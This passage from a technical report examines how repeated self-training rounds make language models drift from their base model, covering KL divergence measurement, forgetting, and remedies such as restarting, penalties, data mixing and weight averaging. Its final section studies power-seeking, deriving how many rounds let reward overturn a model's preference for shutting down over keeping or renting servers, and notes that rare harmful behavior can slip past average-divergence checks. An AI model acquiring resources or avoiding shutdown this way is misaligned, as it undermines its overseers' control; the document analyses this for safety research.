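Some of the gap comes from pooling the tasks. Countdown produced far larger divergences than the other two tasks but not correspondingly larger losses. When calculated for each task separately from the published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other tasks. These correlations also overstate the relationship, since each rests on six results and depends heavily on GRPO's low divergence and low loss. In four of six comparisons between the two fine-tuned versions of a model, the version that moved further from the base model lost less.

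The designs also differ. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training settings widely but used one language model. Chen and colleagues mostly used fixed settings on several models, counted safety among the abilities a model could lose, and estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Together, the results suggest that KL divergence can distinguish a gentle training method from a harsh one on the same task, but they give little reason to trust it for ranking two harsh methods.

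### Later tests

Experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) support a weaker version of both findings. The team trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics. Fine-tuning on solutions from a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse on every kind of task outside mathematics and Qwen worse on many. Reinforcement learning did less damage overall, but it also made the models worse at some tasks. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher than reinforcement learning did. On many tasks, the same training improved one model and made the other worse.

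Reinforcement learning can also do serious damage over a longer sequence of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn. With GSPO, the existing reinforcement learning method with the highest final accuracy, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1% when tested on each task just after learning it, but 55.9% on the same tasks at the end. With fine-tuning, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On 11 outside benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 50.9% to 53.1% after training with three existing reinforcement learning methods and 44.9% after fine-tuning. The paper also introduces a reinforcement learning method that penalizes changes to the weights that moved most on earlier tasks. With this method, the average on the five tasks fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%, and the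 average on the outside benchmarks was 64.3%, above the original model's average.

The learning rate may explain much of what earlier experiments attributed to the source of the data. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares fresh and fixed samples in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. At the same learning rate, fixed samples caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison, but lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting much more. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that well-chosen settings let ordinary fine-tuning achieve similar gains with little or no forgetting, including on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, a lower rate protected old abilities, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

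Fresh samples are one way to limit damage, but stored samples from self-training can work too. In *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) collected a Qwen3 model's own correct solutions to hard problems and trained an earlier checkpoint on them. They then added a scaled-down version of the weight changes to the finished model. In their self-improvement experiments, performance on new problems roughly doubled and performance on old ones also rose.

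Attempts to reproduce the link between divergence and loss have had mixed results:

- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained for safety and then fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, though less in larger models.
- *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that 1.2-billion-parameter models that moved further usually got worse at predicting their earlier training text. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters showed no consistent link.
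- Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught 7- and 8-billion-parameter models new facts from documents. Correlations ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, each based on only six runs.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the abilities most at risk were those that instruction tuning had improved most. On some benchmarks where the pretrained Qwen3-8B had outscored the instruction-tuned version, fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version on unrelated documents raised its score. They conclude that fine-tuning pushed models back toward their pretrained behavior. A model can therefore lose abilities while moving closer to its pretrained version, so a loop that starts from an instruction-tuned model needs two measurements of distance, one from the pretrained model and one from the instruction-tuned model.

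### Small divergence, large change in rare behavior

Because KL divergence is an average over outputs, rare ones contribute little to it. Suppose a model takes some harmful action once in a million outputs, and training raises the rate to once in a thousand. If nothing else changes, then

- KL(trained‖base) = 0.001 · ln(1,000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats
- KL(base‖trained) ≈ 0.0010 nats.

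A model that produces a million outputs a day could go from about one harmful action a day to a thousand while moving only about 0.0059 nats. An exact filter on a problem with a 10% acceptance rate moves the model 2.30 nats, about 390 times as far. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves more generally that, however small the permitted KL divergence, two distributions can differ by any chosen amount in their extreme outcomes if those outcomes are rare enough.

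Estimating KL divergence from samples makes the problem worse. If we sample one output for each of 100 prompts, there is a 90% chance that the trained model never takes the harmful action. In that case, the usual estimate, the average log-probability ratio over the samples, is about −0.001 nats, even though true KL divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) warns of such negative estimates.

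Averaging over prompts can also hide a change. If a behavior goes from 1% to 99% on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing changes on the others, KL(trained‖base) is 4.50 nats on that prompt but 0.00045 on average.

### Prompts outside the training set

Low divergence from the base model on training prompts doesn't guarantee low divergence on other prompts. Cheng and colleagues show why with a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Training changes how likely the model is to pick each strategy, and the change carries over to other prompts to the extent that they resemble the training prompts.

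Suppose the model uses strategies A and B equally often, and training raises A to 90% on three unrelated prompts where only A works. The odds of A over B are now nine to one on each prompt, and KL(base‖trained) is 0.51 nats. In the theory, these effects multiply on a new prompt that fully shares the features of all three, giving odds of 9³, or 729 to one. B falls from 50% to 0.14%, a divergence of 2.60 nats. If only B works on the new prompt, the model will now almost never solve it, even though the divergence on each training prompt is only 0.51 nats.

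Divergence measured on a task's prompts limits how much accuracy on that task can change. Luo and colleagues prove that if the average KL(old‖new) is D nats per output, accuracy can change by at most √(D/2). The limit is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer excludes any change. The guarantee doesn't extend to other tasks.

Two versions of a model can reach nearly the same accuracy on a trained task while an unrelated behavior, such as refusal, shifts by different amounts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports an experiment in which GRPO taught two versions of a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The versions differed in the last stretch of pretraining. The reward concerned only arithmetic, and both versions reached about 59% accuracy. On tests of refusal, one version refused 16.9 percentage points less often than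 it had before GRPO, and the other refused 6.1 points less often.

### What to log each round

A team running a self-training loop should save every round's weights, so that it can go back and test for problems it thinks of later. It should also record which model wrote the training samples and with what sampling settings. The measurements should use the same prompts in every round:

- **Distance from fixed models.** Log KL divergence from the pretrained model, and from the instruction-tuned one if the loop starts there. Report both orders, per token and per output. Comparing next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary at each step, as in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoids negative estimates.
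- **Movement beyond the pass rate.** Calculate the least KL divergence that each prompt's new pass rate requires, and subtract it from the measured value. If a pass rate rises from 10% to 80%, the minimum KL(trained‖base) is 1.36 nats. A measured value of 5 nats would mean that 3.64 came from other changes.
- **Divergence on other tasks.** *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) offers a good template, with divergence measured on every task's held-out prompts after each stage of training. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) adds ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains no task data.
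- **Visible behavior.** Track refusals, response length, the variety of correct solutions and scores on unrelated benchmarks. In one experiment in *Towards Continual Learning*, fine-tuning improved answers to medical questions while sharply shortening the model's reasoning.
- **Rare behavior.** Choose the behaviors in advance, write prompts likely to trigger them, and count how often they occur. If a behavior never appears in 3,000 independent samples, the team can be 95% confident that its rate on those prompts is below about one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate of one in a million the same way would take about three million samples.

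## Which ways of holding a model near its base work, and at what cost?

Three methods tie a model directly to its starting point over many rounds: penalizing it for moving away from a fixed reference model, keeping a constant share of base-model text in the training data, and averaging the new weights with the base model's. All three reduce performance somewhat. Restarting from the base model probably helps too, but it can't remove changes passed on through the training text. Most newer methods limit how far a model moves in one round, but the changes still add up over many rounds.

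### Restarting from the base model

Using PaLM 2-S*, a version of Google's PaLM 2 built for programming, Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the previous round's model. The two resulting models scored about the same on APPS, which supplied the training problems, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval.

This is the most direct evidence for restarting, but it covers only one model and two programming tests, and it includes no measurement of divergence. HumanEval is fairly close to the training task, so the result is weak evidence about translation or refusals. Restarting also didn't prevent the drop in HumanEval scores after the second round of the main experiments.

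The benefit of restarting from the base model likely comes from avoiding side effects that build up in the weights when developers keep training the same model. Iterative maximum likelihood, an older method, samples and trains in small batches without returning to the base model. Singh and colleagues warn that this can move a model far from its pretrained version, so that it does well on the target task but loses its ability to generalize to others.

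Restarting from the base model can't undo drift that is already in the training data, because training that fits the data exactly gives the same result on the training prompts from any starting weights. The starting weights matter on prompts outside the training set, and on the training prompts if training stops early.

Early stopping can make a large difference if developers restart from the base model each round. Suppose, as before, that the base model uses a standard route four times as often as an odd one, and that developers sample at temperature 0.7. Suppose also that each round of training covers 60% of the distance, in log-odds, from the starting weights to the data. If developers continue from the previous weights, the odd route falls to about one in 860,000 correct solutions after ten rounds. If they restart, it still accounts for 3.4% of correct solutions after ten rounds and never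 falls below about 2%. But if training covers 80% of the distance, restarting only delays the loss of the odd route.

Restarting from the base model therefore keeps the trained behavior near the base only to the extent that training is incomplete, and an incompletely trained model hasn't fully learned the samples that passed the filter. Each round must also relearn the whole change from the base model, which takes more training as the samples move further from it. Training the base model on its successors' text also risks the forgetting described earlier.

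### Learners with a shared prior

Research on how languages evolve gives a more exact account of restarting. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before. All learners start with the same prior, meaning the same initial probability for each possible language. Each learner hears some data, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner heard.

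In one example, two languages have prior probabilities of 70% and 30%. Speakers of the common language call a rabbit "gavagai" 90% of the time, and speakers of the rare one do so 10% of the time. The rest of the time, both use another word. Each learner hears one word. If the chain begins with a speaker of the rare language, the chance of speaking the common one is 28% for the first learner, 45% for the second, 65% for the fifth and 70% for the tenth.

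If a learner's language follows the prior, then the language and the data it produces follow the joint distribution that Bayes' rule assumes. The next learner samples its language from the posterior given those data, so its language also follows the prior. The prior is the only distribution that stays unchanged from one learner to the next, as long as every language can eventually lead to every other. If speakers never made a confusing choice of word, this condition would fail and the first speaker's language would last forever.

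Giving each learner more data slows convergence to the prior but doesn't prevent it. If each learner hears ten words instead of one, it takes about 320 learners to close half of the remaining gap. A self-training loop that passes on thousands of examples for a few rounds might not get noticeably closer to the prior.

The theorem depends on all the learners having the same prior. A loop that restarts every round from the same weights comes closest to this. In a loop that continues, each model starts with whatever its predecessors learned. So for ideal Bayesian learners without a filter, restarting would bring the chain back toward the starting model's tendencies, rather than only slow the drift.

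Fine-tuning searches for a single model that fits well, so it is closer to a learner who always picks the most probable language than to one who samples a language. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome for the first kind of learner depends on both the prior and how much information each learner passes on. In the one-word example, a 70% prior for the common language leads to an even split, because each learner adopts whichever language better fits the word. With a 95% prior, everyone ends up speaking the common language, because one word is never enough to outweigh the prior.

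*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models, including loops in which models write training examples for their successors. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the experiments in the 2024 paper used in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same. The 2026 paper uses fine-tuning and identifies several biases that could act as the prior, including preferences for frequent patterns, simple patterns and text that is coherent from one word to the next. Handing 50,000 passages from each round to the next slowed the amplification of bias but didn't eliminate it.

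These biases come partly from the learning algorithm, so a loop that converged to its prior in this sense wouldn't necessarily return to the base model's distribution of outputs. It might end up producing plainer, more repetitive text.

Selection changes where the chain ends. If learners sample, as before, but a filter always passes "gavagai" and passes the other word only half the time, late learners speak the common language 80% of the time instead of 70%. If the filter passes only "gavagai", they speak it 95% of the time. They don't reach 100% because each learner starts again from the shared prior and hears just one word. If each learner hears ten words, they speak it practically 100% of the time. Without a filter, the amount of data affects only how fast the chain converges, but with one it also affects where the chain ends. The prior still determines the choice between languages that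 produce the accepted data equally well, much as outputs that pass an exact filter keep their relative proportions from the base model.

### Penalizing distance

A KL penalty against a fixed reference applies to total drift, so repeating the round doesn't weaken it. It reduces accuracy mostly on hard problems. With a reward of 1 for right answers and β = 0.15, the ideal model solves a problem 99.9% of the time if the base model solved it half the time, 89% of the time if the base model solved it 1% of the time, and only 7% of the time if the base model solved it once in 10,000 attempts.

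Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, describes an older scheme in which developers choose the amount of drift and let β vary. The first work to use reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models set a target KL and adjusted the penalty after each update:

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the gap between measured and target KL, divided by the target and limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the model has drifted too far, β grows by up to 2% per update, so it can double in 35 updates. Runs with different random seeds had about the same final drift, which made them easier to compare. A self-training loop could use the same controller, with the base model as its reference, to aim for a fixed total drift over any number of rounds, though only on the prompts where developers measure it.

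Developers have since moved to a small constant β or none at all. In tests for TMax, a 2026 training recipe for agents that work at a computer's command line, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has no penalty. Moonshot AI's recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, so removing the penalty didn't lead to runaway drift in that run.

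Sessa and colleagues found the same trade-off on Gemma 7B when they varied β from 0.001 to 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger values reduced both drift and reward.

A moving reference sacrifices less reward than a fixed one because the penalty doesn't count movement from earlier rounds. It also limits total drift less, since K exact rounds at penalty weight β allow as much drift as one round at β/K. In experiments on Gemma 2B, Sessa and colleagues penalized distance from a slowly moving reference, with weights from 0 to 2. Stronger penalties slowed the movement away from the starting model and could give more reward for the same amount of drift.

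*Scaling Up RL* (2025) moves the reference only when training goes wrong. In one long run, scores on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped, and in other cases scores leveled off while KL from the reference jumped. It responded by replacing the reference with a newer model and clearing the optimizer's state, the running record of past updates that affects the size and direction of the next ones. Training became stable again and continued to improve, but the two changes were made together, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the new reference. ProRL, another 2025 approach to long training runs, also resets the reference.

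Resetting the reference to the current model lets training continue, but it removes the earlier limit on drift from the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.25. Training to the exact optimum raises the success rate to 36%, with a drift of 0.99 nats. If developers then make that model the reference and train again, the rate reaches 97%. The KL divergence from the new reference is only 0.87 nats, but the drift from the base model is 4.32 nats. Developers who use resets therefore also need to measure drift from a fixed model.

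### Keeping old text in the mixture

Accumulating data slows drift because samples from early rounds stay in the training set. In the earlier example of 47 + 38, proper carrying was four times as common as lucky answers, and a grader gave lucky answers half the reward. If each round's data replace the previous round's, lucky answers fall from 20% of correct answers to 0.8% after five exact rounds and 0.02% after ten. If the data accumulate, with equal weight for every round, they make up 5.7% of correct answers after five rounds and 4.1% after ten. From then on, halving their share requires roughly quadrupling the total number of rounds.

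Accumulation has a clear drawback here because it keeps more of the lucky answers, which the grader was right to mark down. Keeping outputs that would otherwise disappear would be welcome if they were valid but unusual solutions, but accumulation preserves both kinds. It also sets no lower limit on the base model's share of the data, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

A constant share of old text limits how far the model can drift. If a quarter of every round's data comes from the base model's own correct answers, lucky answers in this example never fall below about 8%. Ferbach and colleagues' mixing bound, which applies when the share of reference data is large enough, uses the same idea. Human text can replace the base-model samples, but it keeps the model close to human writing rather than to the base model.

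In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined restarting, accumulation and human data. They began with human-written problems. In each round, the current model wrote new problems, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and standardized the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on everything collected so far. They ran this for five rounds on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

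None of the average scores collapsed, but two common ways of generating problems gave worse results than training on the human data alone. With Self-Instruct, which has the model expand a small set of example tasks, average accuracy on four reasoning tests ended 0.5 to 0.9 points lower. Generating problems by prompting with a few examples did about as badly. Models trained with either method still beat the untrained starting models on average.

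The averages also hid some losses. On grade-school mathematics, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on accumulated data improved the model's strong skills, such as solving problems about money, and worsened its weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues inferred these skills from patterns of right and wrong answers, using labels a language model assigned, and treat the scores as a rough guide.

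The researchers' own method, KITE, aims new problems at the model's weak skills. It makes less probable tokens more likely while the model writes, then keeps problems where the model is uncertain between plausible answers. KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Without the targeting of weak skills, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 45.2% to 43.2%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.5%. Restarting and accumulation were still in place, so they weren't enough to protect performance.

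KITE also kept improving a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over nine rounds, though the gains steadily shrank. The study didn't measure distance from the starting model or compare restarting from that model each round with continuing from the latest one. Some of the improvement may come from the outside model that checked the answers.

Accumulation can prevent collapse without preventing a systematic shift. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) studied political bias in GPT-2's sentence continuations and found that it moved steadily to the right. The paper tested three remedies, which it calls overfitting, preservation and accumulation, but the bias kept growing even when collapse was under control. Different sets of neurons appeared to cause the two problems, which suggests that a remedy for lost quality or variety may not correct a shift in political bias.

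### Averaging weights

Developers can also pull a trained model back by averaging its weights with those of an earlier model:

averaged weights = (1 − η) · earlier weights + η · trained weights

Over many rounds, which earlier model developers average with matters more than η. Suppose each round of training shifts some behavior by the same amount, and behavior changes in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of a neural network. Averaging halfway back to the base model after every round then keeps the total shift from ever exceeding one round's worth, while averaging halfway back to the previous round's model lets the shift grow without limit, at half the rate it would without averaging.

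Averaging toward the base model reduces accuracy as well as drift. For example, if training raises a model's accuracy on a sum from 25% to 90%, the drift is at least 0.95 nats. Halfway between those accuracies in log-odds is 63%, where the drift can be as low as 0.33 nats. That keeps about three-fifths of the improvement with a third of the drift. But any method that stopped at 63% could in principle have equally low drift, so averaging is most useful when it also removes changes that weren't helping. The experiment by Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan suggests that this can happen, since adding back scaled-down weight changes improved both old and new abilities.

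WARP, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several models and combines them by averaging their weights. Sessa and colleagues saw similar benefits from a simpler kind of averaging. On Gemma 7B, they compared a reference that was replaced with the current model every 50 steps with one that moved 2% of the way toward the current model at every step. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the model with the smoothly moving reference drifted considerably less, so the abrupt updates had evidently caused drift that did not increase the reward. Drift still kept growing with the smoother reference.

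Sick and colleagues use the same kind of running average for the teacher in their self-training loop. They used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to test how fast the teacher should follow the student. Without self-training, the model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| How far the teacher moves toward the student per step | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| 100% (no averaging) | 38.1% |
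| 20% | 44.2% |
| 5% | 47.7% |
| 1% | 45.2% |

Without averaging, the loop barely worked. A noisy batch changed the teacher at once, and the altered teacher set the targets for the next batch. With too much averaging, the teacher took up the student's improvements slowly. If the student moves at a steady pace, a teacher that closes 5% of the gap at each step trails it by 19 steps, and one that closes 1% trails it by 99, so averaging only delays total drift.

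Performance held up over 20 rounds. The score was 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both 12 and 20. Scores on this test varied by about 0.8 points between random seeds, so the dip after round seven may be noise. At the end of training, the averaged teacher scored 1.8 points higher than the student.

Effects on other tasks depended on which topics the model wrote problems about. Training on academic subjects and everyday reasoning lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by 8.5 points, while training on academic subjects and grade-school mathematics raised it by 7.6. The mean score on four tests outside the training topics rose in every case, by 0.2 to 3.9 points, so the mean alone would have hidden the 8.5-point loss. Sick and colleagues didn't report KL divergence from the starting model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much drift the averaging prevented.

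### Distilling a stronger model back into the original

Training hard on one batch can improve a model while also changing it in ways that don't help. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, try to keep the improvement and discard the other changes. They first train a copy of the model on a fixed batch for far longer than usual, with little restraint. This copy becomes the teacher. They then go back to the model that generated the batch and train it toward the teacher, with a limit on how far it can move. In its ideal form, the second stage solves

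minimize KL(student‖teacher), subject to KL(student‖original) ≤ ε.

In practice, the researchers score each token in the stored samples by ln(teacher probability / original probability), then raise the probability of high-scoring tokens and lower that of low-scoring ones. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio in the intended direction. This clipping only approximates the KL limit in the formula.

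The test of the method used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, with 1,000 mathematics problems and 16 solutions per problem in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on three competition sets and per-token KL(trained‖starting model). The last two rows come from a run that continued directly from the hard-trained model.

| Model | Average accuracy | KL, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
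| Starting model | 67.9% | 0 |
| Distilled, round 1 | 71.1% | 0.010 |
| Distilled, round 2 | 73.6% | 0.026 |
| Distilled, round 3 | 76.4% | 0.037 |
| Distilled, round 4 | 79.3% | 0.062 |
| Distilled, round 5 | 79.9% | 0.065 |
| Distilled, round 6 | 80.6% | 0.073 |
| No distillation, round 1 | 73.8% | 0.041 |
| No distillation, round 2 | 74.0% | 0.054 |

After two rounds, the distilled model was nearly as accurate as the undistilled one at about half the divergence. It also had more room to improve, while the undistilled model had almost stopped improving. Tightening the penalty in a single stage didn't achieve this. Chen and colleagues found that it mainly lowered the best score the teacher could reach, and that much of the remaining movement away from the base model still came from changes that didn't help.

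In the first round, the distilled model scored 2.7 points lower than its teacher. The method also needs an extra training stage, although that stage is short compared with training the teacher.

Because the limit applies to each round separately, total drift still grew to more than seven times its first-round value. The biggest jump came in round four. By then an ordinary teacher no longer helped, so the researchers trained the model on the difference between a strong model and a weaker, earlier one. This pushed it away from the earlier model and made its answers much longer. In rounds five and six, they used the difference between two checkpoints of a deliberately overtrained model.

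Per-token figures also make the drift look small. If a 10,000-token solution averages 0.073 nats per token, its total divergence is about 730 nats. The experiment covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the reduced movement protected other abilities. The researchers used one of the three competition sets to choose their settings, but accuracy rose by at least eight points on each of the other two.

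### The remedies compared

Developers can combine these remedies. For example, a loop that restarts can also use a penalty or keep old data. The table assumes each remedy is used alone.

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | What can still drift | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart each round | Starting weights | Anything the training text carries | No clear loss on the trained task in one comparison; more training per round |
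| KL penalty, fixed reference | The price of total drift on training prompts | Other prompts and rare behavior | Lower reward, with the largest losses on hard problems |
| KL penalty, moving or reset reference | The price of movement since the last update | Total drift, which grows with each update | Less reward lost; slower movement under a strong penalty |
| Accumulate samples | Examples from every earlier round | The mixture, as the base model's share shrinks | Old mistakes remain; more data to train on |
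| Constant share of human or base-model text | Part of the training distribution | Tasks missing from that text | Smaller gains, because the filter affects only the rest of the data |
| Average with the base model's weights | A point to which every round partly returns | Behavior that changes sharply with small weight changes | Part of each round's improvement |
| Slowly averaged teacher or reference | Short-term stability | Total drift, after a delay | Slower learning if the average moves too slowly |
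| Distill back under a limit | Approximate movement per round | Total drift over the rounds | 2.7 points in the first round of one experiment, and an extra training stage |

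## What does drift mean for arguments about power-seeking?

Some researchers argue that capable AI systems will tend to seek power by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping their options open, because these things help with almost any goal. One reply is that a language model stays close to its pretraining, so it doesn't simply do whatever its reward favors. Repeated rounds of training can weaken this reply, because a small but steady reward advantage can eventually outweigh a strong preference in the base model. This doesn't show that trained models seek power. Filtering would lead to power-seeking only if the reward favored it and the model produced power-seeking outputs for the filter to select.

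### Counting rewards

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) turn the argument into a theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their central concept is retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward for each outcome, readily changes which outcome it picks.

They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. The ghost ending gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit ending gets it in the other four, so an agent that picks the highest reward survives in four cases out of six. Surviving counts as seeking power here because a dead player has no options left.

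The general theorem compares how many ways of assigning a fixed set of rewards to outcomes lead the agent to a small group of outcomes, A, and how many lead it to a larger group, B. If each assignment that leads to A can be rearranged in n ways that lead to B instead, and all these rearrangements are distinct, even across different assignments, then counting them shows that at least n times as many assignments lead to B as to A. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's or the apple's.

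The result also covers agents that don't reliably maximize reward, such as those that pick the outcome with the lowest reward, settle for any outcome above a threshold, or take the best of several random draws. It doesn't cover an agent that runs into the ghost whatever the rewards are.

The result depends heavily on what the rewards are for. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose all of them except climbing down a ladder are fatal. If the rewards are for first moves, most reward assignments favor a fatal one. If they are for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most assignments favor surviving and leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of retargetability less worrying, but also less useful. A filter that checks one written answer arguably resembles the first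 case, while a reward for the final state of a computer system resembles the second.

"Most rewards" also refers to a count of possible rewards, and developers don't choose theirs at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build a misaligned, power-seeking system. They add that a trained network doesn't necessarily pursue its reward in new situations, since rewards change its weights without guaranteeing which goal it learns.

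### What the base model changes

A pretrained model gives some outcomes higher probability than others before any training on rewards, but the counting argument assumes that outcomes differ only in their rewards. Under a KL penalty, the ideal model that Korbak and colleagues derived multiplies each outcome's base-model probability by exp(reward/β), so swapping two outcomes' rewards doesn't swap their probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli's result for the best of several draws assumes that every option is equally likely to be drawn, which isn't true of a language model.

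Suppose an agent has finished a task and can shut down, keep its access to some servers, or rent more servers. The base model is 1,000 times as likely to shut down as to choose either of the other options. The rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order, and β = 1. Even if shutting down gets 0 and renting gets 1, one round makes renting only e (about 2.7) times as likely relative to shutting down, so the agent is still about 368 times as likely to shut down as to rent. It almost always shuts down under all six assignments of the rewards, so it is about as hard to retarget as the player who always runs into the ghost.

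The objection therefore holds for a single round with a substantial penalty. It also holds for any number of rounds if the penalty always measures drift from the base model, because the target never changes.

### How many rounds overturn a preference?

If each round's penalty is instead measured against the previous model, K exact rounds multiply the base model's probabilities by exp(K · reward/β). Shu and colleagues prove this formula but don't apply it to power-seeking. The derivation that follows is new to this report.

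Suppose the base model prefers an ordinary outcome to a power-seeking one by some odds, and the power-seeking outcome earns a higher reward by some gap. After K rounds,

power-seeking probability / ordinary probability = exp(K · gap/β) / odds.

This ratio exceeds one, so that the reward has overturned the base model's preference, when

K > β · ln(odds) / gap.

At odds of 1,000 to 1, with β = 1 and a gap of 1, the right-hand side is 6.9, so it takes seven rounds. The table gives the number of rounds for other values, still with β = 1.

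| Base model's odds against the power-seeking outcome | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 7 rounds | 70 rounds |
| 1 million to 1 | 14 rounds | 139 rounds |
| 1 billion to 1 | 21 rounds | 208 rounds |

Making the base model's preference a thousand times stronger adds only seven rounds when the gap is 1, because the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the odds. Lowering the penalty β has the same effect as adding rounds, so a single round with β below about 0.145 would also overturn odds of 1,000 to 1.

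In the server example, the agent shuts down under all six reward assignments for the first six rounds. From round seven, it is more likely to keep or rent servers than to shut down under the two assignments where shutting down earns nothing. From round 14, the same is true under the two where shutting down earns 0.5, so the agent keeps some power under four of the six assignments, as in Pac-Man. The counting theorem now applies to the agent, which it didn't before iteration.

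The change is slow at first and then fast. With starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against the power-seeking outcome and a gap of 1, its share of the two outcomes is 0.3% after one round and 2% after three, but 52% after seven and 96% after ten. Developers who test every round for this behavior could catch it while it is still uncommon, but they could miss the whole transition if they test only the first and last models.

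Other filters shift the odds at different speeds. Suppose the ordinary outcome starts out 1,000 times as likely as the power-seeking one. If training multiplies each outcome's probability by its reward, and the power-seeking outcome earns twice as much reward, it becomes the more likely one after ten rounds. Repeated best-of-4 sampling takes five rounds if every power-seeking output scores higher than every ordinary one.

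### What would keep the preference in place

Iteration can also make power-seeking less likely. If the reward penalizes the power-seeking outcome by the same gap of 1, the formula implies that seven rounds raise the odds against it from 1,000:1 to about 1.1 million:1. The effect of iteration therefore depends on whether the reward favors or penalizes power-seeking, and the counting theorem can't determine which is true of any particular reward.

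A filter also can't select a behavior that the model never samples. Singh and colleagues used a batch of 240,000 outputs for mathematics. In a batch that size, a behavior that occurred once in 1,000 outputs would appear about 240 times, while one that occurred once in a billion would almost certainly be absent. Training on other outputs could still make the rare behavior more common as a side effect.

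Turner and Tadepalli make the same point about exploration. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards outside that room can't affect what it learns. Suppose the first room has only a key, and a better algorithm can reach the next three rooms, where there is a sword. Swapping the rewards for the key and the sword is then enough to make that algorithm leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because they can find more of the available outcomes. If so, the protection that comes from never sampling an outcome weakens as agents become more capable.

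An exact pass/fail filter applies selection pressure only in the first round. If the ordinary and power-seeking outputs both pass, the odds between them stay at 1,000 to 1 no matter how many rounds follow. But if only the power-seeking output passes, one round removes the ordinary one completely.

A real network may learn general habits rather than the right answer to each prompt, and the effect of even a pass/fail filter can then compound over rounds of training. Suppose an ordinary approach passes on 80% of tasks and one that grabs extra resources passes on all of them. If the network learns only how often to use each approach, the ratio of resource-grabbing to ordinary attempts grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. The resource-grabbing approach would overtake the ordinary one after 31 rounds, even if the ordinary one started out 1,000 times as common.

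Training errors also limit what the formula can predict. Shu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of sampling a high-reward group of outputs at least once. The bound subtracts each round's training error from the group's expected probability. After one round, the power-seeking outcome in the example should have a probability of about 0.27%. If the trained model's probabilities can be off by 0.3 percentage points, the bound guarantees nothing for the next round. The behavior might still become more common, or it might disappear by chance.

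### Quantilizers

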